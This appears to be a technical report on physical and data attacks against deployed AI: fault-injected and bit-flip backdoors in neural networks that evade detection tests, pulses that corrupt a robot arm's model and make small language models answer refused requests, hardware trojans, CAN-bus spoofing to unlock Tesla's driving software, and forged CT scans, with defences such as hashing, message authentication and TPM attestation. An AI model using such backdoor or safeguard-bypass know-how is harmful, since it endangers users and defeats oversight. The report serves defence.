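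According to *ROBBIN* (2026), the success rates of published attacks usually rest on one favourable result on one device. Hammering a real memory chip also flips bits that the attacker did not want, and a stray flip in an exponent can ruin the whole model. *BridgeHammer* (2026) describes a way around this for chips whose ordinary processor and graphics processor share memory, as in Nvidia's Jetson boards. The attacker first maps every bit that flips in a particular memory chip and then designs the backdoor to use those flips. This makes the attack more dependable on that device, but the attacker would presumably have to repeat the mapping for every other unit. The 8-bit format does not prevent such attacks. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) describes a one-bit backdoor in models with whole-number weights that worked 98.9% of the time on average.

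### A backdoor that opens only under a pulse

An attacker can also plant the backdoor before delivery and use a physical fault as the trigger. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) built such an attack on a microcontroller, a small, cheap processor that can run simple models in appliances and sensors.

The researchers first studied how a pulse changed the numbers the chip was handling, and found faults that reliably forced a particular intermediate value to its maximum. They then built a backdoor into the model so that it gave a chosen answer whenever that maximum appeared. In one version, they added altered examples to a tenth of the training data. In the other, they had no training data and edited the finished weights by hand. The resulting models recognised handwritten digits and small photographs about as well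 as before. When the pulse produced the intended fault, the models gave the attacker's answer in 95% to 100% of cases.

Those percentages leave out the pulses that failed, so an attacker would often need several attempts. Hommes and colleagues also made the test board signal the start of the calculation they wanted to hit, whereas an attacker would have to work out the timing from the chip's radiation or power use. A microcontroller running one small model is a far easier target than the chip in a driving computer, and the attack remains untested on the latter.

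The attack matters mostly because it makes a backdoor harder to detect. Common tests for backdoors search for an input pattern that forces one answer, or look for suspicious pictures as they arrive. In this attack the picture is ordinary, and the trigger is a brief fault inside the chip. Hommes and colleagues ran four widely used tests, and the backdoor could evade them. They could adapt the tests to find it, but only by assuming a lot about which fault the attacker would use. Hashes and signatures don't help if the tampering happened before the manufacturer signed the model, because the signed version then contains the backdoor.

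### Pulses against a robot arm

The group that recovered weights from a chip's radiation has also used pulses to disturb a moving robot arm (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026, *FATCAT*). The arm had six joints and took its commands from an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano board. The board ran SmolVLA, an open model that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The task was to pick up a red cube and put it in a box, and the model produced a new plan of 50 small movements about every two-thirds of a second.

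The researchers removed the chip's heatsink and placed a coil over the chip. They left the cameras, the arm and the stored software alone. After each pulse, they gave the model the same pictures again without a fault and compared the two plans. They sorted the faulty plans into three main groups:

- plans that contained invalid numbers, which the software could detect
- plans that moved a joint at least 10° off course but still looked like normal motion
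- erratic plans, which went beyond the joints' limits or jumped more than 10° between one step and the next

In one set of trials, the researchers fired a single pulse while the computer was copying the weights into memory at start-up. Of 163 loads, 17% (about 27) ended with corrupted weights. Of the corrupted loads, 59% gave invalid numbers and 33% gave erratic motion, with a joint ending up 106° to 192° from its correct position. The other two or so changed the plan by less than 6°. The erratic motion continued as long as the damaged weights stayed in memory.

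Other trials targeted a model that was already running. The table gives results as a share of all pulses, so the start-up figures are lower than the shares of corrupted loads.

| When the pulse came | Invalid numbers | Wrong but normal-looking | Erratic | A joint 100° or more off course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, while the weights loaded | About 10% | None | About 5.5% | About 5.5% |
| While the model processed a side camera's picture | 17.5% | 7.2% | None | None |
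| While it combined pictures and instruction | 16.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| During the last steps of planning | 25–32% | None | 3–11% | None |

A single pulse during operation therefore gave a very large error at most once in about 500 attempts. The arm carried out the bad plan within a second, and the next good plans brought it back within about two seconds, with no damage. Two seconds is still long enough to hurt someone standing beside the machine, and twice the arm lunged at one of the researchers. The pulse at start-up is the more serious attack because the effect of one success lasts until someone reloads the model.

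The attack seems to need more access than the few minutes alone with a robot during maintenance that Horvath and colleagues imagine. Their set-up required taking off the heatsink and cooling the chip from outside, and to cause the lasting fault, the attacker has to be there when the robot starts. An owner, a repairer or a supplier would have less trouble. A simpler set-up for under $1,000 also caused faults, so equipment costs are no great obstacle. In the same work, pulses made small language models answer requests that they normally refuse.

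Other hardware shows the same lasting damage as the arm. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, fired about 17,500 single pulses at a plug-in AI accelerator running three image classifiers. At the most sensitive spots, 18% to 31% of pulses cut accuracy below 5%, and it stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. The accelerator reported no error and kept returning answers. Pulses also had this effect when the device was idle with a model already loaded. A check at loading time and evidence recorded at start-up would both miss such a fault because it occurs afterwards.

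### What encryption does to a fault

The Jetson encrypts its main memory by default, so someone who taps the wiring sees only scrambled data. The encryption did not prevent the pulses from doing damage, but it changed the kind of damage.

The chip encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. In a good cipher, every decrypted bit depends on every encrypted bit in the block, so if a pulse changes a single encrypted bit, the whole block decrypts to random values. Decryption produces no error, because any 16 bytes decrypt to some value.

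A 16-byte block holds eight weights in 16-bit floating point. One in 32 random 16-bit patterns has all its exponent bits set to one, which makes it an invalid number. The chance that a damaged block contains at least one invalid number is 1 − (31/32)⁸, or about 22%. This fits the researchers' simulation, in which 23% of damaged blocks in the part of the model that combines pictures and the instruction gave invalid plans. About half of all random patterns also have a magnitude above 1, while real weights are mostly far smaller. In one faulty load on the real arm, eight weights below 0.05 turned into values such as −24,768 and −977.

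Encryption makes a precise attack like OneFlip much harder, because the attacker can no longer change one chosen bit without altering the bits around it. But a flip that would probably have done nothing in unencrypted memory now replaces eight weights with random ones. Horvath and colleagues leave open whether their attacks would be easier or harder without encryption. Faults in unencrypted memory would produce fewer invalid numbers, so more faults would get past a check for such numbers, but they would also produce fewer enormous weights.

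Memory needs an integrity check as well as encryption. The chip would use a secret key to compute a short tag for each block, store the tag, and recompute it whenever it reads the block. If a pulse or an interposer had changed the block, the tags would not match, and the chip could stop before using the data. The tags slow down every read and take up space. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes would add 1 GB to an 8 GB model. An attacker might also get past the check by putting back an old block with its old tag. This matters more for changing data, such as camera pictures, than for weights, which stay the same while the model runs.

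### Checks that run alongside the model

**Error-correcting memory** stores a few extra bits with each group of data, usually enough to repair one wrong bit per group and detect two. It would stop many Rowhammer flips. If the correction comes before decryption, it also stops one wrong bit from becoming 16 wrong bytes. But a strong pulse often damages several neighbouring bits, which can be more than the code handles. Horvath and colleagues note that small AI computers often lack this memory.

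**Duplicate computation** means running the model twice and comparing the answers. It catches a brief fault that affects only one run. If the weights in memory are already damaged, both runs give the same wrong answer, so the second run needs its own copy of the weights. The second run doubles the computing time and the second copy doubles the memory, and a car has little of either to spare.

**Output limits** need far fewer resources. A separate program rejects any plan that contains invalid numbers, leaves the joints' range or moves a joint too far in one step. The researchers defined an erratic plan as one that does either of the last two, so limits set at their thresholds would have rejected every erratic plan. They would also have caught nearly every corrupted start-up load. The threshold of 10° between steps, at 30 steps a second, allows a joint to move 300° a second, so it would rarely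 interrupt normal work. But the limits would have missed the 4% to 7% of pulses that made the arm follow a wrong but normal-looking plan. Cars have the same problem, since a limit on steering angle wouldn't stop a car from steering gently into the wrong lane.

A product that rejects a plan also needs something else to do. The arm's standard software stops when it encounters an invalid number. The researchers changed it to continue with the previous plan, which works for one bad plan but not if every later plan is bad too. An arm can usually stop safely, but a car needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the damaged weights.

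**Test pictures** can reveal lasting damage. Kučerák and colleagues recommend that the computer periodically run a stored picture through the model and compare the result with a stored answer. They also suggest a timer that restarts a frozen accelerator. Comparing only the label would probably miss a OneFlip backdoor, because the altered model labels ordinary pictures correctly. Comparing the scores would work better. In the example above, the flip shifts one score by 0.075 even without the attacker's pattern, which is easy to detect if the hardware gives nearly identical results each time.

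**Hashing the weights** repeatedly is the most direct check for changes in memory. Hashing 8 GB of weights at 2 GB a second, for example, takes four seconds. Doing this once a minute uses about 7% of one processor's time, but a damaged weight can then stay in use for up to about a minute, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 1.7 km. Hashing continuously cuts that to about four seconds, or 110 metres, but takes up the whole processor.

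The checks are easier to fit in if the computer splits the weights into pieces, each with its own reference hash. With 2,000 pieces of 4 MB, each check takes two milliseconds. Checking one piece per camera picture, every 33 milliseconds, covers the whole model in 66 seconds and never delays other software by more than two milliseconds. The computer could also check the most sensitive layers more often, as Horvath and colleagues suggest. If those layers held a twentieth of the weights, checking them all would take 0.2 seconds of hashing.

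The assumed speed of 2 GB a second is reasonable but not guaranteed. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes, which implies less than 1 GB a second. Their estimate for checking a large collection of models implies between 1.4 and 2.8 GB a second. They propose hashing on the graphics processor instead, which reads memory about ten times faster and would cut the time from minutes to seconds. This would also shorten the time between checking the weights and using them, when an attacker can still change them. In a car, the hashing would compete with the driving model for the graphics processor.

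Hashing can't detect a fault that disturbs a single calculation and leaves the weights alone, as most of the pulses fired at the moving arm did. An attacker can also flip a bit in the weights just after one check and use it before the next. The check itself ends in a yes-or-no comparison, which a second pulse might disturb, as Kühnapfel and colleagues disturbed Tesla's secure boot. Repeating the check helps against this, because the attacker would have to defeat every later check too.

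### Chips altered before delivery

All these faults happen to a chip that left the factory in good order, but a supplier could also alter the chip itself. Lee and colleagues describe hardware trojans, circuits that someone adds during design or manufacture without the designer's knowledge. These circuits can leak data, produce wrong results or drain a battery. Factory tests can miss them because a careful attacker makes the circuit act only in rare conditions. The risk grows as companies buy parts of their designs from other firms and outsource manufacturing.

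Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, propose an alteration that adds no circuitry. AI accelerators contain many thousands of multipliers, each made largely of small adders with three inputs. The order of the inputs doesn't change the sum, so a dishonest foundry could swap two wires and the adder would still give the right answer in every test. But the order affects how long each transistor stays switched on, and one common type of transistor gradually slows down the longer it is on. The swap concentrates this wear on a few transistors, which slow down years before the rest.

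Eventually a signal arrives too late for the clock tick, as in a voltage glitch. Manufacturers run chips a little slower than they could to leave room for normal ageing. In the simulations, this margin covered four years of normal wear, so the altered accelerator made no errors until the extra wear had used up the margin.

After four simulated years, rewiring the slowest path of an 8-bit multiplier made it 29% slower than normal ageing would, and the same change made a second common design 48% slower. With every path rewired, 16% of all possible multiplications in the first design could come out wrong. Average accuracy fell by 51 percentage points for image classifiers and by 14 for transformers, the type of model behind most language systems. Heidary and Joardar tested the transformer on a simple task with two possible answers and expect larger losses on harder tasks.

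These results come only from simulation, and nobody has reported finding such a chip in a product. The attacker would need to control the design files or the factory, and could make the model's accuracy collapse but not choose its answers. The attack is dangerous for vehicles and medical devices because units from the same batch would start failing at around the same age, probably after the warranty has ended and while most of them are still in use.

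Some of the checks that catch damaged memory would miss this attack. Hashes of the weights would still match, because the errors are in the arithmetic. Running the model twice on the same chip might give the same wrong answer both times. Test pictures would show the errors once they began, especially if the manufacturer monitored scores from many units for drift. Inspecting a few chips under a microscope could reveal the swapped wires before sale, and Heidary and Joardar note that an attacker who rewires more adders is more likely to be discovered. Comparing results with a second chip would help only if it came from a different foundry, since two chips from the same foundry would slow down together.

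## Giving false inputs to an untouched computer

An attacker can also leave the chip, the software and the model unchanged and alter only the data that reaches them. The computer then works correctly on false information. Tesla owners have done this to their own cars with a plug-in module, and researchers have altered medical scans this way in a working hospital.

### Why a CAN message does not identify its sender

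Bosch introduced the CAN bus in 1986, when a car's control units exchanged data only with each other, over wiring inside the car. A message on a classic CAN bus consists mainly of an identifier, up to eight bytes of data and a checksum. The identifier shows what the data is about, such as wheel speed, and determines which message goes first if two units transmit at once, but it does not show which unit sent the message. Every unit receives every message and uses the ones whose identifiers it needs.

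The checksum lets a receiver detect bits that electrical noise has changed, but any sender can compute a correct one. A device plugged into the bus can therefore send a message under any identifier, and receivers can't tell the message from a real one.

Ken Tindell, an engineer who specialises in CAN, explained in *CAN Injection* (2023) how thieves stole Toyotas by pulling out a headlight to reach the wiring behind it and connecting a device that sent the message for "a valid key is present". This bypassed the cryptography between the key and the car, which still worked as designed.

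### The modules that unlock Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road. Modules that bypass its regional lock cost about €500, according to Electrek's April 2026 report *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access*.

Accounts differ on what false information the module sends. According to Carscoops, it makes the car behave as if it were somewhere Tesla may offer the feature. Talan's *Tesla, Türkiye’de gizlice yaptı* describes fake signals indicating that the car has FSD, and adds that the owner must already have bought the package or a subscription. Korean suspects, however, shared posts promising FSD without payment, so there may be several kinds of module. Some suspects paid only about 30,000 won ($22), according to *80 名特斯拉韩国车主因非法破解激活 FSD 而被移送检方，查扣 21 台设备*, a report on the Chinese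 technology site IT之家. In all these accounts, Tesla's own software does the driving.

Tesla checks its cars' logs for abnormal behaviour. According to Electrek, owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey reported that Tesla had woken their cars remotely, found the module and restricted them to basic Autopilot. In China, Tesla told some owners, including people who had paid for FSD, that it had permanently banned them from using it. It also warned owners by email that they were fully liable for any accident and that it might refuse warranty repairs.

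The ban may not always be permanent. Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* (2026) quotes the in-car notice, which told owners that some features might return after a software update. BASENOR's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026) reported in August that some banned owners had regained FSD, but its evidence was a single post on X.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the modules. Teslarati wrote that more than 100,000 owners in China had "reportedly" installed them, but named no source. *بعد اختراق 100 ألف سيارة.. تسلا تتخذ قرارا صارما* (2026), from the Egyptian news site El Balad, gave the same number for cars that Tesla had detected worldwide, also without a source. The figure deserves little weight because the two reports use it for different quantities.

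There is clearly demand in China for unlocking Tesla's FSD. Tesla charges 64,000 yuan (about $9,000) for it there without having released all of its functions, while online sellers and workshops charge from several thousand to 30,000 yuan to unlock it, according to *特斯拉FSD低价破解生意盯上中国车主* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界. CarNewsChina's *Tesla's FSD has an illicit market in China* (2025) had already reported that industry insiders attributed the popularity of such modifications to the missing features and Tesla's high price. In November, Tesla sent a legal notice to a media outlet that had livestreamed a road test of an unlocked car. In *小螺号｜特斯拉FSD破解引风波*, a commentary in Beijing News, 白 (2026) accepted that Tesla was legally in the right but blamed the grey market on the company's delays, since some owners paid seven years ago.

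Tesla's Korean subsidiary reported the weakness to the transport ministry as a cybersecurity threat, and on 31 March the ministry warned owners that using it was illegal, according to Digital Today. By 28 April there had been 85 recorded attempts to use it, according to figures from a member of parliament in The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded*. By then the ministry had asked the police to investigate.

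Reports differ on whether police arrested the 80 suspects they announced in October. SlashGear's *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode* says they did, and Mint's *Tesla FSD crackdown* (2026) uses both "booked" and "arrested". The two Korean reports do not support "arrested", as neither mentions anyone in custody. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that police booked the suspects, which means opening a formal case against them. *중국산 테슬라에 ‘FSD’ 몰래 켰다…80명 무더기 송치*, in the Seoul newspaper Segye Ilbo (세계일보), reports that police passed the cases to prosecutors, who will decide on charges. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won ($15,000).

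Neither report mentions a crash. The police said they had confirmed safety risks because an unlocked car might misread the road or act against the driver's intentions. They gave no example, and the approved version can also make such mistakes. A better argument for the ban is that nobody has certified the feature on these cars. Most Teslas in Korea come from the Shanghai factory and must meet Korean safety standards, while a trade agreement exempts cars built in the United States from those standards.

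The police applied a law that forbids owners to change, install, add or delete software that affects safe driving. A module that only sends messages arguably does none of these things to the car's own software. The police treat any activation outside Tesla's official updates and approvals as an illegal modification, and a court may have to decide whether they are right.

### What message authentication adds and what it costs

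Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC), a standard from AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and their suppliers, gives CAN messages the proof of origin they lack. The sending and receiving units share a secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a short code from the identifier, the data and a counter, and transmits the code with the data. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. A module without the key cannot produce a valid code. The counter goes up with each message, so the receiver also rejects a valid message that the module has recorded and sent again.

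One common SecOC setting uses three bytes for the authentication code and one for the counter. Those four bytes take up half the data space in a classic CAN message, so a unit that used to fill all eight bytes now has to send two messages. A bus running at the common speed of 500,000 bits a second can carry about 4,500 full-length messages a second, and carmakers cannot double the traffic on a bus that is already more than half full. The newer CAN FD format carries up to 64 bytes, so the same four bytes take up only 6% of a full message.

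A three-byte code has about 16.8 million possible values. An attacker who filled the bus with guesses would need about an hour, on average, to get one forged message accepted. The flood would disrupt the car long before that, and a receiver that counted rejected messages would detect it within a second.

The keys are harder to manage than the codes. Both sides hold the same key, so any unit that can check a code can also produce one, and an attacker needs to extract the key only from the least protected unit that has it. Kühnapfel and colleagues found keys in ordinary memory even on Tesla's Autopilot computer. Someone also has to load the right keys whenever a workshop replaces a unit, so independent repairers depend on the manufacturer. SecOC also doesn't stop a genuine unit that an attacker controls from sending false data, because that unit signs the data with the correct key.

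A manufacturer could control a paid or regional feature without shared keys. Tesla's servers, for example, could sign a permission for one particular car, and the driving computer could check the signature with Tesla's public key before switching the feature on. A module that imitates messages on the bus could not forge that signature. The signature would protect only the permission, so speed, steering angle and other readings that change many times a second would still need something like SecOC.

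### A false scan in a real hospital

A CT scanner builds a three-dimensional picture of the body from X-rays and sends it over the hospital network to an archive, where radiologists and AI software open it. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues changed scans on their way to the archive. With the hospital's permission, they covertly entered a radiology department and took about half a minute to connect a small off-the-shelf computer between the scanner's workstation and the network. They could then connect to it wirelessly. When they scanned a medical dummy, the device intercepted the pictures, which crossed the network unencrypted.

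The researchers trained one neural network to add lung tumours and another to remove them. To alter a scan, their software cuts out a small cube, erases the middle, uses the network to fill the gap with tissue that fits the surroundings, and pastes the cube back. This takes milliseconds, so the scan arrives without a noticeable delay.

Three radiologists then judged altered and genuine scans without knowing about the attack. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases with an added tumour and declared 94% of the patients whose tumours had been erased from the scans healthy. The researchers then told them about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still accepted 60% of the added tumours and missed 87% of the removed ones. An AI model that had won a million-dollar competition for detecting lung cancer accepted every added tumour.

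Three radiologists are a small panel, and in practice doctors can also consider symptoms and earlier scans. A biopsy would reveal that a tumour had been added to a scan, but the patient would already have gone through the procedure. Erasing a real tumour from a scan is more dangerous because a healthy-looking scan gives nobody a reason to check, and the attacker's device, if still in place, could alter the next scan too.

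Most research on defences has focused on detecting forgeries. *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that learns what genuine scans look like and scores how far a suspect scan departs from them. Given one genuine scan and one with an added tumour, it rates the forged scan as more suspicious about 90% of the time, up from 79% for earlier detectors of its kind. For removed tumours the figure is 96%. The detector would help an investigator with a handful of suspect scans, but it is poorly suited to routine screening. A hospital that makes 50,000 scans a year and accepts false alarms on 5% of them would have to review 2,500 genuine scans, probably without finding a forgery.

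A digital signature shows much more clearly whether a scan has been altered. If the scanner signs each scan as soon as it creates it, any later change makes the signature invalid. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already offered signatures and encryption when Mirsky and colleagues ran their test, but a hospital benefits only if its scanners, archive and viewers all use them. Older equipment often doesn't, and a viewer that rejected every unsigned scan would prevent doctors from seeing most of the archive.

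### False data from connected medical equipment

Many medical AI products depend on data from another company's equipment. Mitra and colleagues examined 15 devices with FDA clearance and judged 11 of them vulnerable to false data. For each of the 11, they found a known weakness in something the device connects to or runs on. For GI Genius, the weakness was in endoscope cameras. For two systems that examine the retina for disease, it was in a camera that came with a Windows 7 computer. For some diabetes products, it was in Android phones or a blood glucose meter. The other four devices connect through Bluetooth or the internet, but the researchers listed no specific weakness for them.

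Mitra and colleagues based this finding on documents and vulnerability reports and did not attack the devices. They also chose the 15 devices themselves and had to guess the type of model in eight of them. The finding therefore does not show that 73% of medical AI devices are open to such attacks. It does support the conclusion that securing the AI device alone is not enough, because an attacker can start from a weaker device next to it.

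Manufacturers have been slow to examine this risk. By April 2025, the public summaries for more than 65% of the AI devices the FDA had authorised either described no security assessment or described one that used a method Mitra and colleagues consider inadequate. No summary mentioned a security assessment before 2014. Checks on incoming data would also catch ordinary faults. Mitra and colleagues cite an analysis of the FDA's adverse event reports, which found that more than 80% of the reported events with AI devices involved missing or wrong data, mostly without any attacker.

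### What would help

A computer can receive false data and still pass remote attestation, in which it sends another party signed evidence of the software it started. That evidence can be accurate, but it doesn't cover the pictures and readings that arrive later. A Tesla with an added module on its CAN bus would presumably pass, as would a hospital computer that displays a forged scan.

An authenticated sensor protects the data as well. The camera or glucose sensor holds a key and attaches an authentication code to each picture or reading, as SecOC does for CAN messages. An interposer on the cable can then no longer change the data unnoticed, and if the code also covers the time of the measurement, the computer can detect pictures that arrive late. In a car, calculating the codes needs dedicated hardware. An eight-megapixel camera that records 12 bits per pixel and 30 pictures a second produces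 360 MB a second, so an ordinary processor that handles 2 GB a second could keep up with only five such cameras, with no time left for other work.

Authentication proves which sensor a picture came from but not that the scene was real, so a camera will sign a picture of a screen held in front of it. An owner also has years to extract the sensor's key. As with SecOC, a workshop that replaces a camera has to pair the new one with the computer.

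A plausibility check tests whether a value is physically possible, regardless of who sent it. Blood glucose rarely changes by more than about 0.2 mmol/L a minute, so an insulin system can reject a reading that jumps from 6 to 16 mmol/L in five minutes. An attacker can stay within the limit by changing the readings slowly. If the error grows by 0.1 mmol/L with each five-minute reading, it reaches 3.6 mmol/L after three hours, enough to make the system give a considerable overdose. A finger-prick test would expose the drift because it measures glucose separately.

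Independent sensors provide that kind of comparison all the time. In a car like Sony Honda's, an attacker who erased a pedestrian from the camera picture would also have to erase the matching echoes from the LiDAR and radar, at the same position and the same moment. The comparison has to happen before the model merges the three sources, or in separate software, because a model that relies mainly on the camera may give the other sensors too little weight to change its output. Sensors also disagree without an attack, for instance when low sun blinds a camera. If a check on every picture raised a false alarm once in a million pictures, a car processing 30 pictures a second would have one every nine hours of driving. Requiring ten disagreements in a row makes false alarms much rarer but delays the alarm by a third of a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about nine metres.

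Comparison helps only if the sensors do not share a weak point. If three sensors report over one unauthenticated bus, an attacker can forge all three readings there. Comparing sensors does not help with the Korean cars, because whether they may use FSD depends on the factory that built them, and no sensor measures that. GI Genius gets pictures only from the endoscope. If someone altered the video before it reached the device, the by-pass would send the same altered video to the monitor, so the doctor would have nothing to compare it with.

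## How a trusted platform module works

Message authentication, signed camera pictures and encrypted weights all depend on secret keys. Some products keep these keys where software can read them, as Tesla's Autopilot computer did. A TPM has its own memory for keys, which the rest of the computer cannot read directly, and it can allow a key to be used only if the computer started particular software.

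The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the standard for trusted platform modules (TPMs). By 2013, PC makers had been fitting TPMs for more than a decade (Osborn and Challener, *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, 2013). Version 185 of the current standard, TPM 2.0, came out in March 2026 (Trusted Computing Group, *TPM 2.0 Library*). The group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) sets out the basic design, and the group was still publishing corrections to that edition this August.

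### Inside the chip

A TPM on its own chip is a small computer with a processor, working memory and permanent memory. It can compute hashes, encrypt, sign and generate random numbers. Its working memory holds the keys in use and the platform configuration registers (PCRs), which store the record of which software has started. Its permanent memory holds counters and a few random numbers called seeds, which never leave the TPM and from which it derives its most important keys.

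The TPM has room for only a few keys at a time, so it encrypts the others, and the computer can keep them in ordinary storage. An attacker who gains access to that storage can delete the encrypted keys but cannot read them. If the attacker changes one, an integrity check fails when the TPM tries to load it.

Software outside the TPM can only write a command into a buffer and read the response. These commands do most of the work in a vehicle or medical device:

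| Command | What the TPM does |
|---|---|
| TPM2_PCR_Extend | Hashes a new measurement into a register |
| TPM2_PCR_Read | Returns register values without a signature |
| TPM2_Quote | Signs a statement of register values |
| TPM2_Create | Makes a key or a sealed secret and returns it in encrypted form |
| TPM2_Load | Takes an encrypted key or secret back in for use |
| TPM2_Unseal | Returns a sealed secret if its conditions hold |
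| TPM2_ActivateCredential | Decrypts a challenge that ties one key to another |
| TPM2_NV_Increment | Raises a counter by one |

The TPM acts only when it receives a command, and it cannot read the main processor's memory, the camera or the CAN bus. If the computer sends it the hash of forged firmware, the TPM records the hash, and the forged firmware runs. The Trusted Computing Group deliberately designed it this way. A computer may enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately, and someone else decides how to respond.

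The TPM also cannot check whether a measurement is true. The first measurement comes from a short program that the main processor runs immediately after a reset. This program is a root of trust outside the TPM. An attacker who replaced it could send the TPM the hashes of genuine software while starting different software. Manufacturers therefore try to store the program where nobody can rewrite it, such as in the fixed memory of the main chip.

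### A register that keeps the whole history

Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM joins the old value and the new measurement end to end (written ||) and stores the hash of the result:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function, now usually SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. Most registers start at zero after a full restart. *PRA-TLS* (2026) lists 24 PCRs, numbered 0 to 23, the usual number in a PC. The standard leaves the number to separate specifications for each kind of product, so a car's TPM could differ. With several registers, a computer can record its firmware in one and its operating system loader in another, so a change in one register doesn't affect the other.

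A much simpler rule shows how the chain behaves. Suppose the register holds a number from 0 to 100, and each step computes

new = (7 × old + m) mod 101

where m is the measurement and "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. The register starts at 0. The firmware measures 12, the operating system 45 and the AI model 30.

- Firmware: 7 × 0 + 12 = 12
- Operating system: 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, which leaves 28
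- Model: 7 × 28 + 30 = 226, which leaves 24

A computer with the right software therefore always ends at 24. The table shows what happens when something differs.

| What started | Measurements | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| The right software | 12, 45, 30 | 12, 28, **24** |
| A changed model | 12, 45, 31 | 12, 28, **25** |
| The first two steps swapped | 45, 12, 30 | 45, 24, **97** |
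| Bad firmware | 13, 45, 30 | 13, 35, **73** |
| Bad firmware that picks the last number | 13, 45, 82 | 13, 35, **24** |

The swapped sequence happens to pass through 24 before reaching 97. Such coincidences are common with only 101 possible values.

The last row shows a forgery. The root of trust measured the bad firmware before running it, so the 13 is already in the register and the firmware cannot remove it. But the bad firmware now controls what the computer sends to the TPM, so it can calculate a last number that brings the register back to the expected value. The register holds 35, and 7 × 35 = 245, which leaves 43 after dividing by 101. To reach 24, the firmware needs to add −19, which has the same effect as adding 82 because the two numbers differ by 101.

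This works because anyone can reverse the toy rule by subtracting. Nobody knows how to reverse SHA-256, so the firmware would have to try one measurement after another until the hash matched. That would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A trillion computers making a trillion attempts a second each would need around 4 × 10⁴⁵ years.

### The log that explains the register

A register value alone gives a verifier (the party that checks the evidence) little information about which programs ran. The verifier could keep a list of acceptable final values, but a computer with ten programs, each with three approved versions, has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, acceptable combinations. The computer therefore also keeps a log with an entry for each measurement. The TPM does not protect this log, so an attacker can edit it.

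The register makes such edits detectable. *TPMSpy* (2026) describes the check as three links: a genuine TPM signed the register values, the log's hashes belong to known programs, and replaying the log gives the signed values. In the toy example, bad firmware that behaves normally afterwards leaves the register at 73. If it writes 12, 45 and 30 in the log to hide itself, replaying the log gives 24 instead of 73, which exposes the edit. If it writes an accurate log, the verifier finds a 13, which matches no approved firmware.

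### Measured boot and secure boot

In a measured boot, each program hashes the next one and extends a PCR with the result before handing over control. The main processor does the hashing and sends the TPM only the short result. Hashing a model of several gigabytes adds a few seconds to the start-up.

Secure boot stops the startup process when it finds a bad signature. It needs no outside party, but it leaves no evidence that an outsider could examine. Measured boot records such evidence in the module's registers without stopping the startup, so it is useful only if someone checks the registers or the release of a secret depends on their values.

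Many products use both secure boot and measured boot because each covers cases that the other misses. Secure boot accepts any program with a valid signature, including an old one with a known flaw. *Peacock* (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of BlackLotus, malware that got past secure boot on PCs by using a vulnerable loader with a valid signature. To stop it, the manufacturer has to get a list of banned loaders onto every machine. Measured boot would record the old loader's hash, and a verifier could reject that hash on the day someone discovered the flaw, without first updating the device.

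Measured boot alone would let forged driving software run in an offline car, because nobody would see the registers until later. Secure boot would block the software immediately.

The Berlin researchers needed to disturb only one comparison with fault injection to make the Autopilot computer accept their certificate. If the fixed start-up program had also measured the certificate and the first loader into a TPM, the forged versions would have produced a different register value even though the comparison had gone wrong. An attacker would then have had to disturb or fake the measurement too, which is more work but probably still possible for someone with the board on a bench.

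Secure boot can stop a patient's device from starting when a storage fault has changed only one harmless file. Measured boot would let the device start and record the discrepancy. A designer might therefore make the device halt if the software that controls a motor has a bad signature, but only measure the software that draws the menus.

Measurements can also identify who signed a program instead of which exact program ran. A hash identifies the exact program, but the verifier needs a new value after every update. The signer's identity stays the same across updates, but it can't distinguish the current version from a flawed one by the same company. The Trusted Computing Group suggests recording both when a verifier may need to reject particular versions. For an AI model that the manufacturer updates every few weeks, the hash of the weights is more useful, because a signature shows only that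 the manufacturer approved this version at some point.

### Two keys with different jobs

When a TPM signs its register values, two keys let the verifier confirm that the signature came from a real TPM and not from a program imitating one.

The endorsement key identifies the TPM. The TPM derives it from one of its seeds, and in practice no two TPMs have the same key. The TPM's manufacturer issues a certificate for the public half, while the private half stays inside the TPM. The endorsement key normally only decrypts, so it cannot sign the register values itself.

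The attestation key signs only data that the TPM generated itself or outside data that the TPM has checked. Without this rule, an attacker who controlled the operating system could write a false statement of register values and have the TPM sign it. Every statement that the TPM generates begins with a fixed header, and the TPM will not use the attestation key on outside data that begins with the same header. A verifier who finds the header at the start of a signed statement can therefore be confident that the contents came from the TPM.

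Any program with access to the TPM can create an attestation key, so the verifier has to link it to the certified endorsement key. The procedure works like this:

1. The device sends the verifier the endorsement certificate and a public description of the attestation key. The description states, among other things, that the key is restricted and cannot leave its TPM.
2. The verifier checks the certificate with the TPM manufacturer's public key.
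3. The verifier makes up a random secret and encrypts it for the endorsement key. It also binds the secret to the attestation key's name, which is a hash of the description.
4. The TPM decrypts the secret only if it holds that endorsement key and has loaded an attestation key with exactly that name.
5. The device returns the secret, which shows the verifier that both keys are in the same TPM.
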